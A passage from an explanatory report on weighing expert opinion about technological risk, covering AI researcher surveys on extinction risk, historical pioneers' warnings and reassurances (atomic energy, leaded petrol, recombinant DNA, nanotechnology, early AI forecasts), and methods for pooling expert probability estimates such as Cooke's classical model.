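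To make it harder for recipients to decide whether to take part based on their opinions about risk, AI Impacts said in its emails only that the survey was about the future of AI progress. It also offered $50 for the survey, which took about 16 minutes, after a pilot study had shown that payment brought in many more people. However, the emails linked to earlier surveys in the series, so a curious recipient could have guessed that there would be questions about extinction.

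Grace and colleagues also compared the sample of 369 respondents with 589 people who had not responded. Respondents were less likely to be women or to work in industry. Most of the characteristics they checked had no significant association with respondents' forecasts, so having too few people from one group probably did not change the results much. However, the comparison can't show whether professors who didn't respond hold the same views as those who did.

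Only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social effects of machines smarter than people, which suggests that the survey did not mainly attract people preoccupied with the subject. Response bias among the most eminent researchers could go either way, because famous sceptics may dismiss the survey as silly and famous worriers may feel that giving interviews is a better use of their time.

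### How wording and timing change the answers

Respondents in 2023 also saw one of three questions about human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) give the results for each wording in an earlier version of the paper.

| What the question asked about | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing this | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
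| Humans' inability to control AI causing this | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances causing this within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The second result should not be higher than the first, because extinction from losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI by any route. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, and a gap this large between the two means would arise by chance less than 1% of the time (own calculation). Mentioning a specific cause seems to have made extinction feel more likely.

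Critics could object that the well-known 5% figure depends on a particular phrase. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says that everyone who completed the survey answered two different questions about outcomes of this kind, and that the four versions of the question produced similar medians. This is a fair defence of the claim that many AI researchers take the danger seriously, but weaker support for the 5% figure itself, because all four versions could share a bias.

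Grace and colleagues mention one possible source of such a bias. In a study connected with the 2022 forecasting tournament, college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI were lower by a factor of almost a million after they saw the odds of some other unlikely events. AI researchers are used to working with numbers and may be harder to sway, but nobody knows how far a few examples would have lowered their 5% estimate.

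Wording also strongly affected forecasts of when machines will outperform people. Researchers who gave the date when the chance would reach 50% put it 17 years away on average, while the probabilities that others gave for fixed dates implied 34 years. The forecast was 2047 when the survey asked about automating all tasks and 2116 when it asked about automating all occupations, although the two events are nearly the same. Researchers' citations and experience had no significant effect on the same kind of forecast.

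Question wording affects comparisons between senior and junior researchers less than it affects the estimates themselves. If a phrase adds three points to everybody's estimate, the difference between the two groups stays the same. The comparison would be biased only if wording swayed one group more than the other. This is possible, but AI Impacts has not reported testing it.

An open question can give a very different impression. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not* describes a survey that asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries what worried them most about AI. But a researcher can think that extinction has a 5% chance and still worry most about something more likely. In the AI Impacts survey, 86% of respondents thought that false information, such as faked videos, deserved substantial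 or extreme concern, the highest share for any danger on the list.

Researchers' opinions have also changed more over time than they differ between age groups. In the 14 months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which included the launch of ChatGPT, the forecast date for machines that outperform people at everything moved 13 years earlier. The share of respondents who wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 70% in 2023. Most of this rise came early, since *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) had already found 68% in a similar survey.

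The change seems to have continued. In 2023, 35% of respondents said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in a newer survey want to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. The questions differed, so some of the difference in results may come from the wording. Even so, anyone who quotes a famous researcher's opinion from 2021 should check whether that researcher still holds it.

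### Familiarity with arguments about AI risk

Respondents' estimates varied more with how much they had thought about the danger than with their seniority. In the 2023 survey, those who had thought a lot about the question gave human extinction from AI a median probability of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about it. The two groups did not differ on the question with five outcomes, where both gave the worst outcome a median of 5%. Because most people answer in round numbers, a small difference in opinion can change a median a lot or not at all.

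Field measured familiarity more directly, using the lists of terms described earlier. Many of the 111 experts knew little of the literature on AI risk. Among the academics, 70% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, and 63% had at most heard of scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Experts who knew these terms were more concerned. Only 15% of those familiar with scalable oversight agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others.

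Field suggests that some experts are sceptical about AI risk because they haven't read the arguments. This explanation would fit the finding that citations hardly predict opinions about risk, since a researcher can be highly cited without having read about instrumental convergence. If it is right, a listener should give less weight to a machine learning professor who dismisses the danger without knowing the literature.

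But as with the experts in the 2022 tournament, the worry may have come before the reading. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 researchers are worried, and that 60% of the worried ones and 20% of the others read the literature on risk. Even if the reading changes no one's mind, 43% of the readers will be worried, compared with 11% of the non-readers (own calculation). Field's results could look the same whether reading makes researchers worry or worry leads them to read.

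Field's recruitment makes the survey results harder to interpret. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship in Cambridge, which also funded the study. They made up only about 9% of respondents, but their opinions were extreme. Their average agreement that people overstate catastrophic risks from AI was 1.57 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.13 for the whole sample.

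The small group of safety researchers could account for most of the link between familiarity and concern. Field found a correlation of −0.23 between knowing about instrumental convergence and agreeing that people overstate the risks. If the safety researchers' familiarity was 1.5 standard deviations above average, they would contribute about −0.18 of that correlation (own calculation). Among everyone else, familiarity may have had little connection with concern.

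Only about 10% of the people Field emailed took part, and Field acknowledges that those already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond. That could make the sample more worried than AI researchers in general. It could also distort the link between worry and familiarity with AI safety, for instance if sceptics who had read widely on the subject were tired of it and declined.

Field also ran a small experiment that bears on the two explanations. Participants rated the same statements before and after reading one of four short texts, chosen at random. Three of the texts warned about dangerous technology, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that did not mention extinction. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but too little to show that the texts had any effect. This counts somewhat against the idea that unfamiliarity explains scepticism. However, only 87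 people got past this stage, about 22 per text, and five minutes of reading cannot make someone familiar with a field's literature.

The 2022 tournament was a longer test of the same idea, and months of argument with experts hardly changed the superforecasters' views. This suggests that hearing the arguments isn't enough to make a sceptic worried, at least one with a good forecasting record and a lot of practice at weighing arguments.

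By contrast, 55% of AI researchers in the 2023 survey said that misunderstandings of AI research explain people's concerns about future risks to a large extent or almost entirely. Field's data give this view a little support, since the most concerned participants knew slightly less about machine learning than the others. Both groups had gaps in their knowledge, and a survey of opinions can't show which gap leads to worse forecasts.

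Researchers could test whether knowledge changes people's opinions by assigning places on a full AI risk course at random and surveying people before and after it. In the meantime, a listener can ask an eminent sceptic to explain the main argument for concern, and ask an eminent researcher who is worried to explain how current systems work. A poor answer is a reason to discount that person's opinion, whether knowledge usually shapes people's opinions or their opinions usually shape what they learn.

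### Nuclear waste and nanotechnology

Studies of older technologies have compared scientists by field, which may matter more than seniority to someone weighing experts' opinions. For *Politics and Scientific Expertise* (1993), Richard Barke and Hank Jenkins-Smith surveyed 1,011 scientists and engineers about nuclear waste. Life scientists saw greater risks in nuclear energy and its waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did.

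Physicists know how radioactive material decays and how well containers hold it, and biologists know what it does to living tissue if it escapes, so each group could claim to know more about the danger. But the life scientists also saw more environmental risk in general, which knowledge of nuclear waste can't explain. As in the 2022 tournament, part of the disagreement seems to come from a general outlook that people bring to any particular danger.

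Opinions about nuclear risk also varied by employer. Among scientists in the same field, those who worked for universities or for state and local governments saw greater risks than those who worked for private laboratories or federal organisations, or as business consultants. People may adopt the opinions that suit their employer, or choose an employer whose work they already consider safe. In the AI Impacts survey, by contrast, researchers in universities and companies both gave extinction a median probability of 5%. But people in industry were much less likely to respond, and those most committed to their company's products may have been the least willing.

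For *New Risk or Old Risk, High Risk or No Risk?*, Maria Powell (2007) interviewed American university scientists about nanotechnology, which uses particles and structures a few millionths of a millimetre across. Scientists who developed the materials tended to think the materials posed no new or serious risks. Toxicologists and others who studied effects on health and the environment were more likely to see new dangers and a great deal of uncertainty. Interviews are better for learning how people reason than for measuring how common each opinion is, and Powell's could not establish which group was right.

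Differences between fields can affect advice even when seniority makes no difference within a field. The most cited people in nanotechnology are likely to be those who invented its materials and methods, so a ministry that invites the ten most cited researchers would get a panel mostly of developers. If they think like the developers Powell interviewed, the panel will be more reassuring than one that included toxicologists, and the ministry could easily mistake the panel's agreement for agreement among scientists in general.

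## Case histories of pioneers' warnings and reassurances

Each case history below was chosen because a founder made a dated statement about whether a technology would work or do harm, and later events provide evidence about whether the statement was right. The table sorts four older disputes by what each person said and whether the harm occurred.

| | Harm came | Harm has not come |
|---|---|---|
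| Warned | Szilard (atomic energy); Hamilton and Henderson (leaded petrol) | Berg (recombinant DNA); Drexler (self-replicating nanomachines) |
| Reassured | Rutherford (atomic energy); Midgley (leaded petrol) | Watson (recombinant DNA); Smalley (self-replicating nanomachines) |

Alice Hamilton and Yandell Henderson were experts on poisons who had not helped develop leaded petrol. The table includes them because they were Midgley's main opponents.

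### Atomic energy

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the discoverer of the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting that anyone who looked for a source of power in transforming atoms "was talking moonshine". Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a post on a physics blog, defends the remark. Rutherford was discussing experiments that fired protons at atoms, which do use far more energy than they yield. But his biographer quoted a broader claim from the same talk, that people were unlikely ever to control atomic energy well enough to make it commercially valuable. The first nuclear chain reaction ran on 2 December 1942, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary*, and power stations followed in the 1950s.

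Out-of-date knowledge can't explain Rutherford's mistake, since he ran the Cambridge laboratory where James Chadwick had discovered the neutron a year earlier. He also had no obvious financial interest in the answer.

Rutherford may not have meant what he said about atomic energy. Backreaction cites the historian John Jenkin, who argues that Rutherford deliberately played it down because he feared a terrible new weapon. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* reports that he worried people would release this energy before they had learned to live in peace. But a 1923 newspaper report, *The Power of the Atom*, already describes him as doubtful that anyone could tame the atom, so he may have sincerely held the same opinion for ten years. If Jenkin is right, the remark isn't evidence of poor judgement, though it misled listeners just as badly.

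Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had recently fled Germany, read about the speech in a newspaper. He had never worked in nuclear physics, but he had read a novel by H. G. Wells about atomic bombs. While crossing a London street that autumn, he saw how a chain reaction might work. The BBC's *A Point of View* treats the exact date as uncertain because he told the story in two versions. Neutrons have no electric charge, so atomic nuclei don't repel them as they repel protons. If an element gave off two neutrons for each one it absorbed, and each of those split another atom, the number of splittings would double at every step. About 80 doublings would split a kilogram of uranium (own calculation).

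Szilard had the right general idea but most of the details wrong. The historian Alex Wellerstein writes on the blog Nuclear Secrecy that Szilard's 1934 patent named no element that would work. Its main example passed neutrons back and forth between carbon and beryllium, with each reaction setting off only one more, and it needed bound pairs of neutrons, which nobody had observed. A version in which beryllium released two separate neutrons would have consumed energy. Wellerstein concludes that it was reasonable to dismiss the idea at the time. A commenter on the post replies that bound pairs of neutrons were a respectable idea in 1934, since Rutherford had proposed them in 1920.

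The discovery of nuclear fission in late 1938 supplied the missing element, uranium. Even then, Enrico Fermi, a more eminent physicist than Szilard, answered "Nuts!" when Isidor Rabi passed on the idea of a chain reaction. Asked to explain, Fermi said a chain reaction was a remote possibility, perhaps 10%, according to *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future* on If Anyone Builds It, a website promoting a book that warns about AI. Rabi objected that 10% was not remote. Fermi's estimate has a poor Brier score of 0.81, but anyone who took it seriously would have had ample reason to prepare.

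Szilard came closer to predicting the outcome, although Rutherford was right about the proton method. Szilard had little to gain from alarming people, and he assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. But a government that consulted both men in 1934 would have had good reason to believe Rutherford, because nobody yet knew what a bomb would be made of.

### Leaded petrol

In December 1921 a General Motors team led by the engineer Thomas Midgley found that a few grams of tetraethyl lead in a gallon of petrol stopped engines from knocking, a fault in which fuel ignites at the wrong moment. The following year the US Surgeon General asked whether the makers had considered public health, a question about toxicology rather than engines, Midgley's field. *A 'Gift of God'?*, by Rosner and Markowitz, recounts that Midgley replied that they had no experimental data but expected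 the average street to contain too little lead to detect.

Midgley also had a lot to gain from the additive. Kovarik (2005) reports in *ETHYL* that Midgley expected it to bring in about $36 million a year. In 1925 he told chemists that no other known material could do the job, but his own laboratory had studied alcohol and other alternatives for years, so ignorance doesn't excuse the statement.

In October 1924, five of the 49 workers at a New Jersey plant that made the additive tetraethyl lead died of lead poisoning, and 35 others fell severely ill. Midgley blamed the workers' carelessness. At a press conference, he washed his hands in the additive and said he would happily do so every day. He did not mention that he had taken a long holiday in Florida the year before to recover from lead poisoning.

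Alice Hamilton, a doctor at Harvard, was known for finding more than 500 cases of lead poisoning among workers in Illinois. She doubted that anyone could make leaded petrol safe, because nobody can control conditions across a whole country the way a factory can control its own. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist and expert on poison gas and car exhaust, had turned down a study of the additive that General Motors offered him because he wanted more independence. In 1925 he predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using the fuel before the public and the government noticed.

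Henderson and Hamilton were both right about the slow harm, which fell within their own field. Henderson also told reporters that one faulty car on Fifth Avenue could cause mania in people along the street, but nothing like that happened.

The majority of experts were wrong about leaded gasoline. Rosner and Markowitz report that most public health professionals thought it unfair to ban the fuel without definite proof of harm. One prominent defender, Emery Hayhurst, was secretly a paid consultant to the company that sold it. In 1926 a committee of university scientists, after a seven-month study of 252 workers, found "no good grounds" for a ban. The committee warned that wider use might cause chronic disease that its study could not detect, and it asked the government to keep investigating, but the government did not.

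Industry paid for the research instead. For about forty years the leading authority on lead was Robert Kehoe, a professor of physiology and the medical director of the company that made the additive. Unlike Midgley, he was speaking about his own field. Kehoe held that the body copes with lead below a threshold, which Kovarik puts at 60 micrograms per decilitre of blood for children. US authorities now act at 3.5, about a seventeenth of that level, according to *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century*.

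Clair Patterson, the scientist who did most to overturn Kehoe's view, was a geochemist. He had needed extremely clean samples to work out the age of the Earth, and noticed that lead had contaminated almost everything. In a 1965 article, he argued that people were absorbing dangerous amounts of lead. Kehoe reviewed the article for the journal and called Patterson "woefully ignorant", but recommended publishing it so that others could demolish it. Patterson was trespassing in medicine, to use Ballantyne's term, but he had a skill at measuring lead that medical researchers lacked.

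Leaded petrol had left the US market by 1986. In a survey from 1976 to 1980, nearly 80% of young American children had more than 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood. McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, estimate that over 170 million living Americans had high exposure as small children. They also estimate that the population had lost 824 million IQ points to lead by 2015, or about 2.6 per person (own calculation). Some of the lead came from paint and pipes, but Midgley's reassurance was still badly wrong.

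Midgley later helped to develop CFCs, a family of refrigerant gases. In 1930 he breathed some in and used it to blow out a candle, to show that the gases were neither poisonous nor flammable. He was right about both, but CFCs turned out to damage the ozone layer, which nobody was thinking about at the time.

### Recombinant DNA

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, made the first artificial hybrid of DNA from different organisms in 1972. Two years later he led a group of scientists who asked colleagues everywhere to stop certain experiments of this kind. They feared that altered bacteria might spread cancer genes or resist antibiotics. Researchers universally observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. In February 1975, about 150 of them met at Asilomar in California to agree on safety rules.

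Berg's public warning began with someone else's objection. In 1971 his student Janet Mertz described a plan to put genes from a monkey tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher teaching the course she was attending, rang Berg to object. Berg at first saw no real danger, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025). He was indignant, according to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025), but he dropped the experiment.

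James Watson, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, signed Berg's letter and soon called himself a "jackass" for doing so. He wanted the pause lifted with or without safety rules. He fairly objected that nobody could measure the risks, but this was equally a reason to doubt his own confidence that they were small.

Later evidence has supported Watson. Berg, who wrote the warning, says in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* (2004) that the people who had seen no risk were right. By then, researchers had done hundreds of millions of experiments with no documented harm to public health, and biologists had learned that genes also move between species in nature. The blog Evilutionary Biologist (2008) uses the episode to argue against similar regulation of newer technologies.

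That large number of safe experiments is strong evidence that ordinary work carries little risk. If 300 million similar experiments caused no outbreak, the chance per experiment is very probably below one in 100 million (own calculation, using the usual 95% limit). But the Asilomar rules sorted experiments into four levels of danger and required the strictest containment for the most dangerous, such as putting cancer genes into a human virus, so the safety record doesn't show what would have happened if people had done those in ordinary laboratories.

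The warning also stopped short of predicting disaster. David Baltimore, who signed the letter, later said the scientists didn't know what would stop the technique from causing danger. That uncertainty can justify a short pause even if the danger is unlikely.

Much of the question lay outside the signatories' field. They knew how to join DNA, but specialists in infection were better placed to judge whether an altered bacterium could survive in people and spread. Critics have faulted the signatories for leaving biological weapons and the ethics of altering humans off the agenda. Berg replies that those problems were still far in the future.

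Berg's warning was only partly testimony against interest. The signatories were stopping their own work, but Berg says they wanted the research to go ahead and did not want other people to set the rules, and he thinks raising the alarm themselves won them public trust. Some also had commercial hopes. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the pause, and Yi reports that Berg knew about the plans.

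### Self-replicating nanomachines

The engineer Eric Drexler popularised the idea of molecular nanotechnology. In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, he imagined "assemblers", machines the size of large molecules that would build things atom by atom, including copies of themselves. If one could copy itself in 1,000 seconds, ten hours would allow 36 doublings, producing about 69 billion machines. Drexler warned in the book that replicators able to feed on ordinary matter could escape and destroy the living world, an outcome that became known as "grey goo".

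Richard Smalley, a Rice University chemist who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, replied to Drexler in *Scientific American* in 2001 that molecular assemblers were impossible. He argued that chemical reactions involve many atoms at once, so an assembler would need many tiny fingers to control them, and there would be no room for the fingers. Atoms would also stick to the fingers and not come off. Drexler answered that he had never proposed such fingers, and that every living cell contains molecular machines that build proteins. In a published exchange in 2003, Smalley objected that biological machinery works in water and can't make materials such as steel.

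Smalley knew much more practical chemistry than Drexler, whose case rested on calculation and design, but neither man was an expert on whether a machine could live off a natural environment. Both also had something at stake. Public fear of nanotechnology threatened the government funding Smalley had campaigned for and the company he had co-founded to make carbon nanotubes. Drexler's reputation depended on assemblers being possible.

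Forty years after Drexler's book, nobody has built a self-replicating nanomachine, so Smalley was closer to the truth about the danger in that period. His much stronger claim, that such machines are impossible, has not been proven. Drexler later became somewhat more reassuring. In 2004 he and Chris Phoenix wrote that nanoscale factories would not need free-living replicators, and that a dangerous replicator would be hard to build by accident. They still worried about deliberate misuse.

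### Early forecasts of artificial intelligence

AI's founders made many forecasts of when machines would reach particular abilities, and the dates they gave have passed. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and prove an important new mathematical theorem. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997, about thirty years later than they had predicted. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation.

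Both men knew as much about AI as anyone at the time. They had seen programs go from nothing to proving theorems in logic within a few years, and assumed that progress on harder tasks would be about as fast. Optimism also helped the young field attract money. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had no standing in computer science, argued that progress was about to stall. He was more accurate about the next twenty years, though he underestimated what computers could eventually do.

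In a seldom-quoted prediction from the same 1965 book, Simon expected people to keep their advantage longest in physical work in rough, unpredictable surroundings and in jobs that depend on meeting others face to face. He was largely right, as machines still did such work poorly decades later.

Minsky's most consequential error was in the opposite direction. In *Perceptrons* (1969), he and Seymour Papert correctly proved limits on what simple neural networks with one trainable layer could compute. They also expected the extension to several layers to be "sterile", though they called this an intuitive judgement that needed research. Today's AI systems are neural networks with many layers. Geoffrey Hinton kept working on such networks through decades when most AI researchers thought they were a dead end. His belief that they would work was one of the best long-run feasibility forecasts any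 AI researcher has made.

### Hinton on radiologists

In 2016 Hinton told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it was obvious that AI would read scans better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten.

Hospitals did not follow the advice. The New York Times reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, employed more than 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016. The clinic used AI widely, but mostly to assist radiologists by sharpening images and flagging possible problems. American training programmes offered a record number of places in diagnostic radiology that year. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly in 2016, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

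This defence is partly fair. Software did become very good at some narrow tasks in reading scans, which was the part of the forecast closest to Hinton's expertise. But employment also depends on things he had not studied. Radiologists advise other doctors and carry out procedures, the law holds someone responsible for a missed tumour, and faster reading can lead hospitals to order more scans. Wise found that predictions from 1890 to 1940 were also less accurate about a technology's effects than about the technology itself.

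Hinton has also underestimated the pace of AI progress. In 2023 he said that he had until recently expected general-purpose AI to take 20 to 50 years, and now thought it might take 20 or less. Because his errors run in both directions, a listener couldn't correct for them by adding ten years to every forecast.

### LeCun on language models

Yann LeCun has made unusually specific claims about what language models can't do. In a January 2022 interview, he used the example of pushing a table with an object resting on it. Everyone knows that the object moves with the table, but he said that no text explains this, so even a vastly larger language model would never learn it from text alone. By 2023, language models were correctly predicting that the object would move. Whether they understood why is debatable, but LeCun had chosen the example because he expected them to fail.

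In 2023 he gave a mathematical argument. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer irretrievably off course, the chance that an answer of *n* tokens stays correct is

P(correct) = (1 − *e*)^*n*.

With *e* at 1%, a 1,000-token answer would be correct about once in 23,000 attempts. The formula is right, but the conclusion depends on the assumption that the model can't recover from an error. If the model repairs 99.9% of its slips, *e* falls to 0.001%, and the chance of a correct answer rises to 99% (own calculation). AI systems now complete programming tasks that take a human expert hours, which would be practically impossible if errors accumulated as LeCun supposed.

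He also predicted in 2023 that nobody sensible would be using language models of this kind five years later. That forecast can't be fully judged until 2028, but the leading systems were still based on such models in late 2026.

LeCun foresaw the main method for training language models but later underestimated what it could do. In 2016 he compared intelligence to a cake, in which learning to predict unlabelled data was the sponge that made up most of it, learning from labelled examples was the icing, and learning from rewards was the cherry. Developers have since built language models largely in this way, first training them to predict enormous quantities of text.

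### What Hinton, Bengio and LeCun say about risk now

Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yoshua Bengio and LeCun, said in December 2024 that AI had a 10% to 20% chance of causing human extinction within thirty years. According to Forbes Australia, he said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that superintelligence is closer than expected and that we don't know how to control it. The first statement gives a probability, but nobody can score it until the 2050s.

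Bengio puts less weight on the exact figure, and told the Wall Street Journal in October 2025 that even a 1% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction would be unacceptable. LeCun does not share this worry. He expects people to design AI systems with objectives and limits that keep them obedient, and sees no reason why an intelligent machine would want to dominate anyone.

Although the three shared a prize, their recent work differs. Bengio has made risk his main subject. He has chaired an international scientific report on AI safety, and in 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit that tries to build AI that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely, and has since mostly given talks and interviews. He has co-written policy articles on extreme risks, but his last major line of technical research was on how neural networks learn. LeCun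 works on systems that learn how the physical world behaves and use this to plan. He argues that such systems would be easier to control than language models, so he treats safety as a feature of the design he favours rather than a separate subject of study.

Bengio is the only one of the three whose recent work alone clearly makes him an expert on AI risk. He turned to the subject because he had become worried, so his expertise doesn't show that he is right. Each man also has a stake in his position. Bengio raises money for safety research, and LeCun left Meta to start a company whose approach competes with language models. Hinton has less money at stake, but his warnings have brought him a large audience.

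LeCun's and Hinton's scored forecasts don't settle the matter either. LeCun's mistakes about language models are a reason to discount him when he says that some ability is far away. They are weaker evidence about whether people could control a very capable system, since none of his failed predictions was about control. Hinton's mistake about radiologists is a reason to doubt his sense of how fast AI changes the world outside the laboratory, and an extinction forecast with a thirty-year limit depends partly on that speed.

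### Why the cases do not give a success rate

In the table of older disputes, half of the entries proved right and half wrong. The split would be even however good or bad founders' judgment is, because each dispute pairs a warning with a reassurance, and one of the two proves right.

A collection of founders' statements without opponents would still be biased, because people remember mistakes better than correct reassurances. Writers rarely mention a chemist who correctly said that a new dye was harmless. Suppose that founders gave 1,000 reassurances and 20 proved wrong. If writers remember half of the mistakes and 1% of the rest, they will recall about ten of each, and founders will seem to be wrong 50% of the time instead of 2% (own calculation). The novelist Arthur C. Clarke proposed in 1962 that a distinguished but elderly scientist who calls something impossible is very probably wrong.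 He supported this with notorious errors, which would make the claim look true whether or not it was.

Warnings are also hard to judge because people may act on them. Suppose 40 out of 100 warnings concern real dangers. If governments heed three quarters of the warnings and the precautions work nine times in ten, only 13 of the 40 harms will occur (own calculation). Someone checking later would count 87 false alarms, including 27 real dangers that the warnings had averted. Berg's warning could in principle be such a case, at least for the most dangerous experiments.

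A warning can also help bring about what it describes. In 1939 Szilard drafted the letter, signed by Albert Einstein, that told President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The letter encouraged the American effort that produced the first atomic bomb. Reassurances, unlike warnings, discourage precautions, and officials' trust in Midgley and Kehoe allowed lead to accumulate for decades.

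Whether a warning or reassurance appears accurate also depends on when someone judges it. In 1926, when the committee found no good grounds for a ban, a historian could have classed Midgley's promise to the public as a reassurance that had proved correct and Henderson's prediction as a false alarm. Patterson's measurements began to reverse that verdict about forty years later.

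## Combining expert opinions into one estimate

Suppose a government wants a single figure for the chance that a new technology causes a catastrophe this century. A pioneer of the technology says 20%, a panel of experts says 3%, and a group of forecasters with good track records says 0.4% (these figures are invented). The government must decide how much weight to give each opinion and which kind of average to take. The kind of average can matter as much as the weights, though people argue mostly about the weights.

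### Averaging probabilities or log-odds

The simplest method is to average the probabilities, which gives (20 + 3 + 0.4)/3 = 7.8%. Another is to average the log-odds. The odds of an event with probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*), so a probability of 20% means odds of 0.25. The natural logarithms of the three odds are −1.39, −3.48 and −5.52. Their average is −3.46, which converts back to a probability of 3.0%.

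| | Average of probabilities | Average of log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 7.8% | 3.0% |
| Pioneer's weight doubled | 10.9% | 5.0% |
| Equal weights, but the forecasters say 0.04% | 7.7% | 1.4% |

With equal weights, the choice of method changes the estimate by a factor of 2.6. Doubling the pioneer's weight changes it by a factor of 1.4 or 1.6, depending on the method. To get 3.0% by averaging probabilities, the government would have to cut the pioneer's weight from a third to about 7% (own calculation). In the last row, where the forecasters' estimate is ten times lower, the average of probabilities hardly changes, while the average of log-odds falls by half.

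Averaging probabilities makes sense if the government thinks that one of its three sources is right but doesn't know which. Averaging log-odds makes more sense if all three are rough readings of the same risk, and each is as likely to be three times too high as three times too low. Averaging log-odds also handles new evidence more consistently. If a discovery doubles each source's odds, averaging log-odds doubles the pooled odds too, while averaging probabilities raises them only 1.8 times (own calculation). Colson and Cooke (2017) note in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* that statisticians have recommended geometric averaging, which includes the log-odds method, partly for this reason.

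One weakness of the log-odds method is that a single forecast of zero makes the average zero, regardless of the other forecasts. Such forecasts were common in Tetlock's long-range exercise. Nobody can score enough forecasts of catastrophes to test which method is better, so a careful report would give the results of both.

Experts often give ranges instead of single figures, and averaging the ends of those ranges can give a misleading result. Suppose one expert is 90% sure that a quantity lies between 0 and 1, and another is 90% sure that it lies between 10 and 11. Averaging the ends gives a range of 5 to 6, which is as narrow as either expert's range, even though each expert gives at most a 10% chance that the quantity lies there. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, call this a common and severe mistake. They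 recommend averaging the experts' whole probability distributions, which here would give a range of about 0 to 11.

### Cooke's classical model

Performance weighting gives more weight to experts who score better on questions with known answers. The best-known version is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke and colleagues introduced in the 1980s. Analysts have used it to estimate ice sheet melt, mistakes by air traffic controllers and the danger from an erupting volcano on Montserrat. Cooke (2016) sets out the calculation in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*.

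1. *Calibration questions.* The analyst writes questions from the experts' field, often about ten. The experts don't know the answers, but the analyst knows them or soon will. One American study asked how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef tested positive for salmonella in 2016 (200 did). For each question, an expert gives three values: one that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, one with a 50% chance and one with a 95% chance.
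2. *Calibration score.* The three values create four intervals, which should contain the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. Call these shares *p*ᵢ, and let *s*ᵢ be the shares that the expert actually achieved on *N* questions. The analyst calculates 2*N* Σ *s*ᵢ ln(*s*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ), which is zero for a perfect match and grows as the match gets worse. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a value at least this large by bad luck.
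3. *Information score.* The analyst finds the range that covers every expert's values and the true answer, and usually adds 10% at each end. If *r*ᵢ is the share of this range that lies in an expert's interval *i*, the information score is Σ *p*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ/*r*ᵢ), averaged over the questions. Narrower answers score higher.
4. *Cut-off and weights.* Experts with a calibration score below a cut-off get no weight. Everyone else gets a weight proportional to calibration score × information score. The analyst tries different cut-offs and keeps the one that gives the pooled answers the best combined score on the calibration questions.
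5. *Pooling.* The analyst uses these weights to average the experts' distributions on the questions that the government actually wants answered.

The cut-off is there so that experts can maximise their expected weight in the long run only by stating what they really believe.

Suppose two experts answer ten calibration questions. For expert A, the truth falls in the four intervals one, four, five and zero times, which gives a calibration score of 0.68. Expert B is overconfident. The truth falls outside B's 90% range on six questions, three at each end, which gives a calibration score of 0.0018. B's ranges cover a tenth of the full range and A's cover half, so B has the higher information score, 1.76 against 0.37. Multiplying each expert's two scores still gives A about 79 times B's weight (own calculation). Calibration scores can differ by factors of hundreds or thousands, but one information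 score is seldom more than a few times another, so experts can't gain much weight by giving narrow ranges.

Overconfidence is common among experts. In *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*, Colson and Cooke report that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 applications of the model were statistically accurate.

### Performance weights against equal weights

Performance weights usually look good on the questions used to set them. For a fairer test, Colson and Cooke took 33 studies from 2006 to 2015 and split each study's calibration questions in every possible way. They set the weights on 80% of the questions and scored the pooled answers on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, a result that would happen by chance about one time in a thousand. With more recent studies added, Cooke and colleagues found that performance weights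 did better in 42 of 49.

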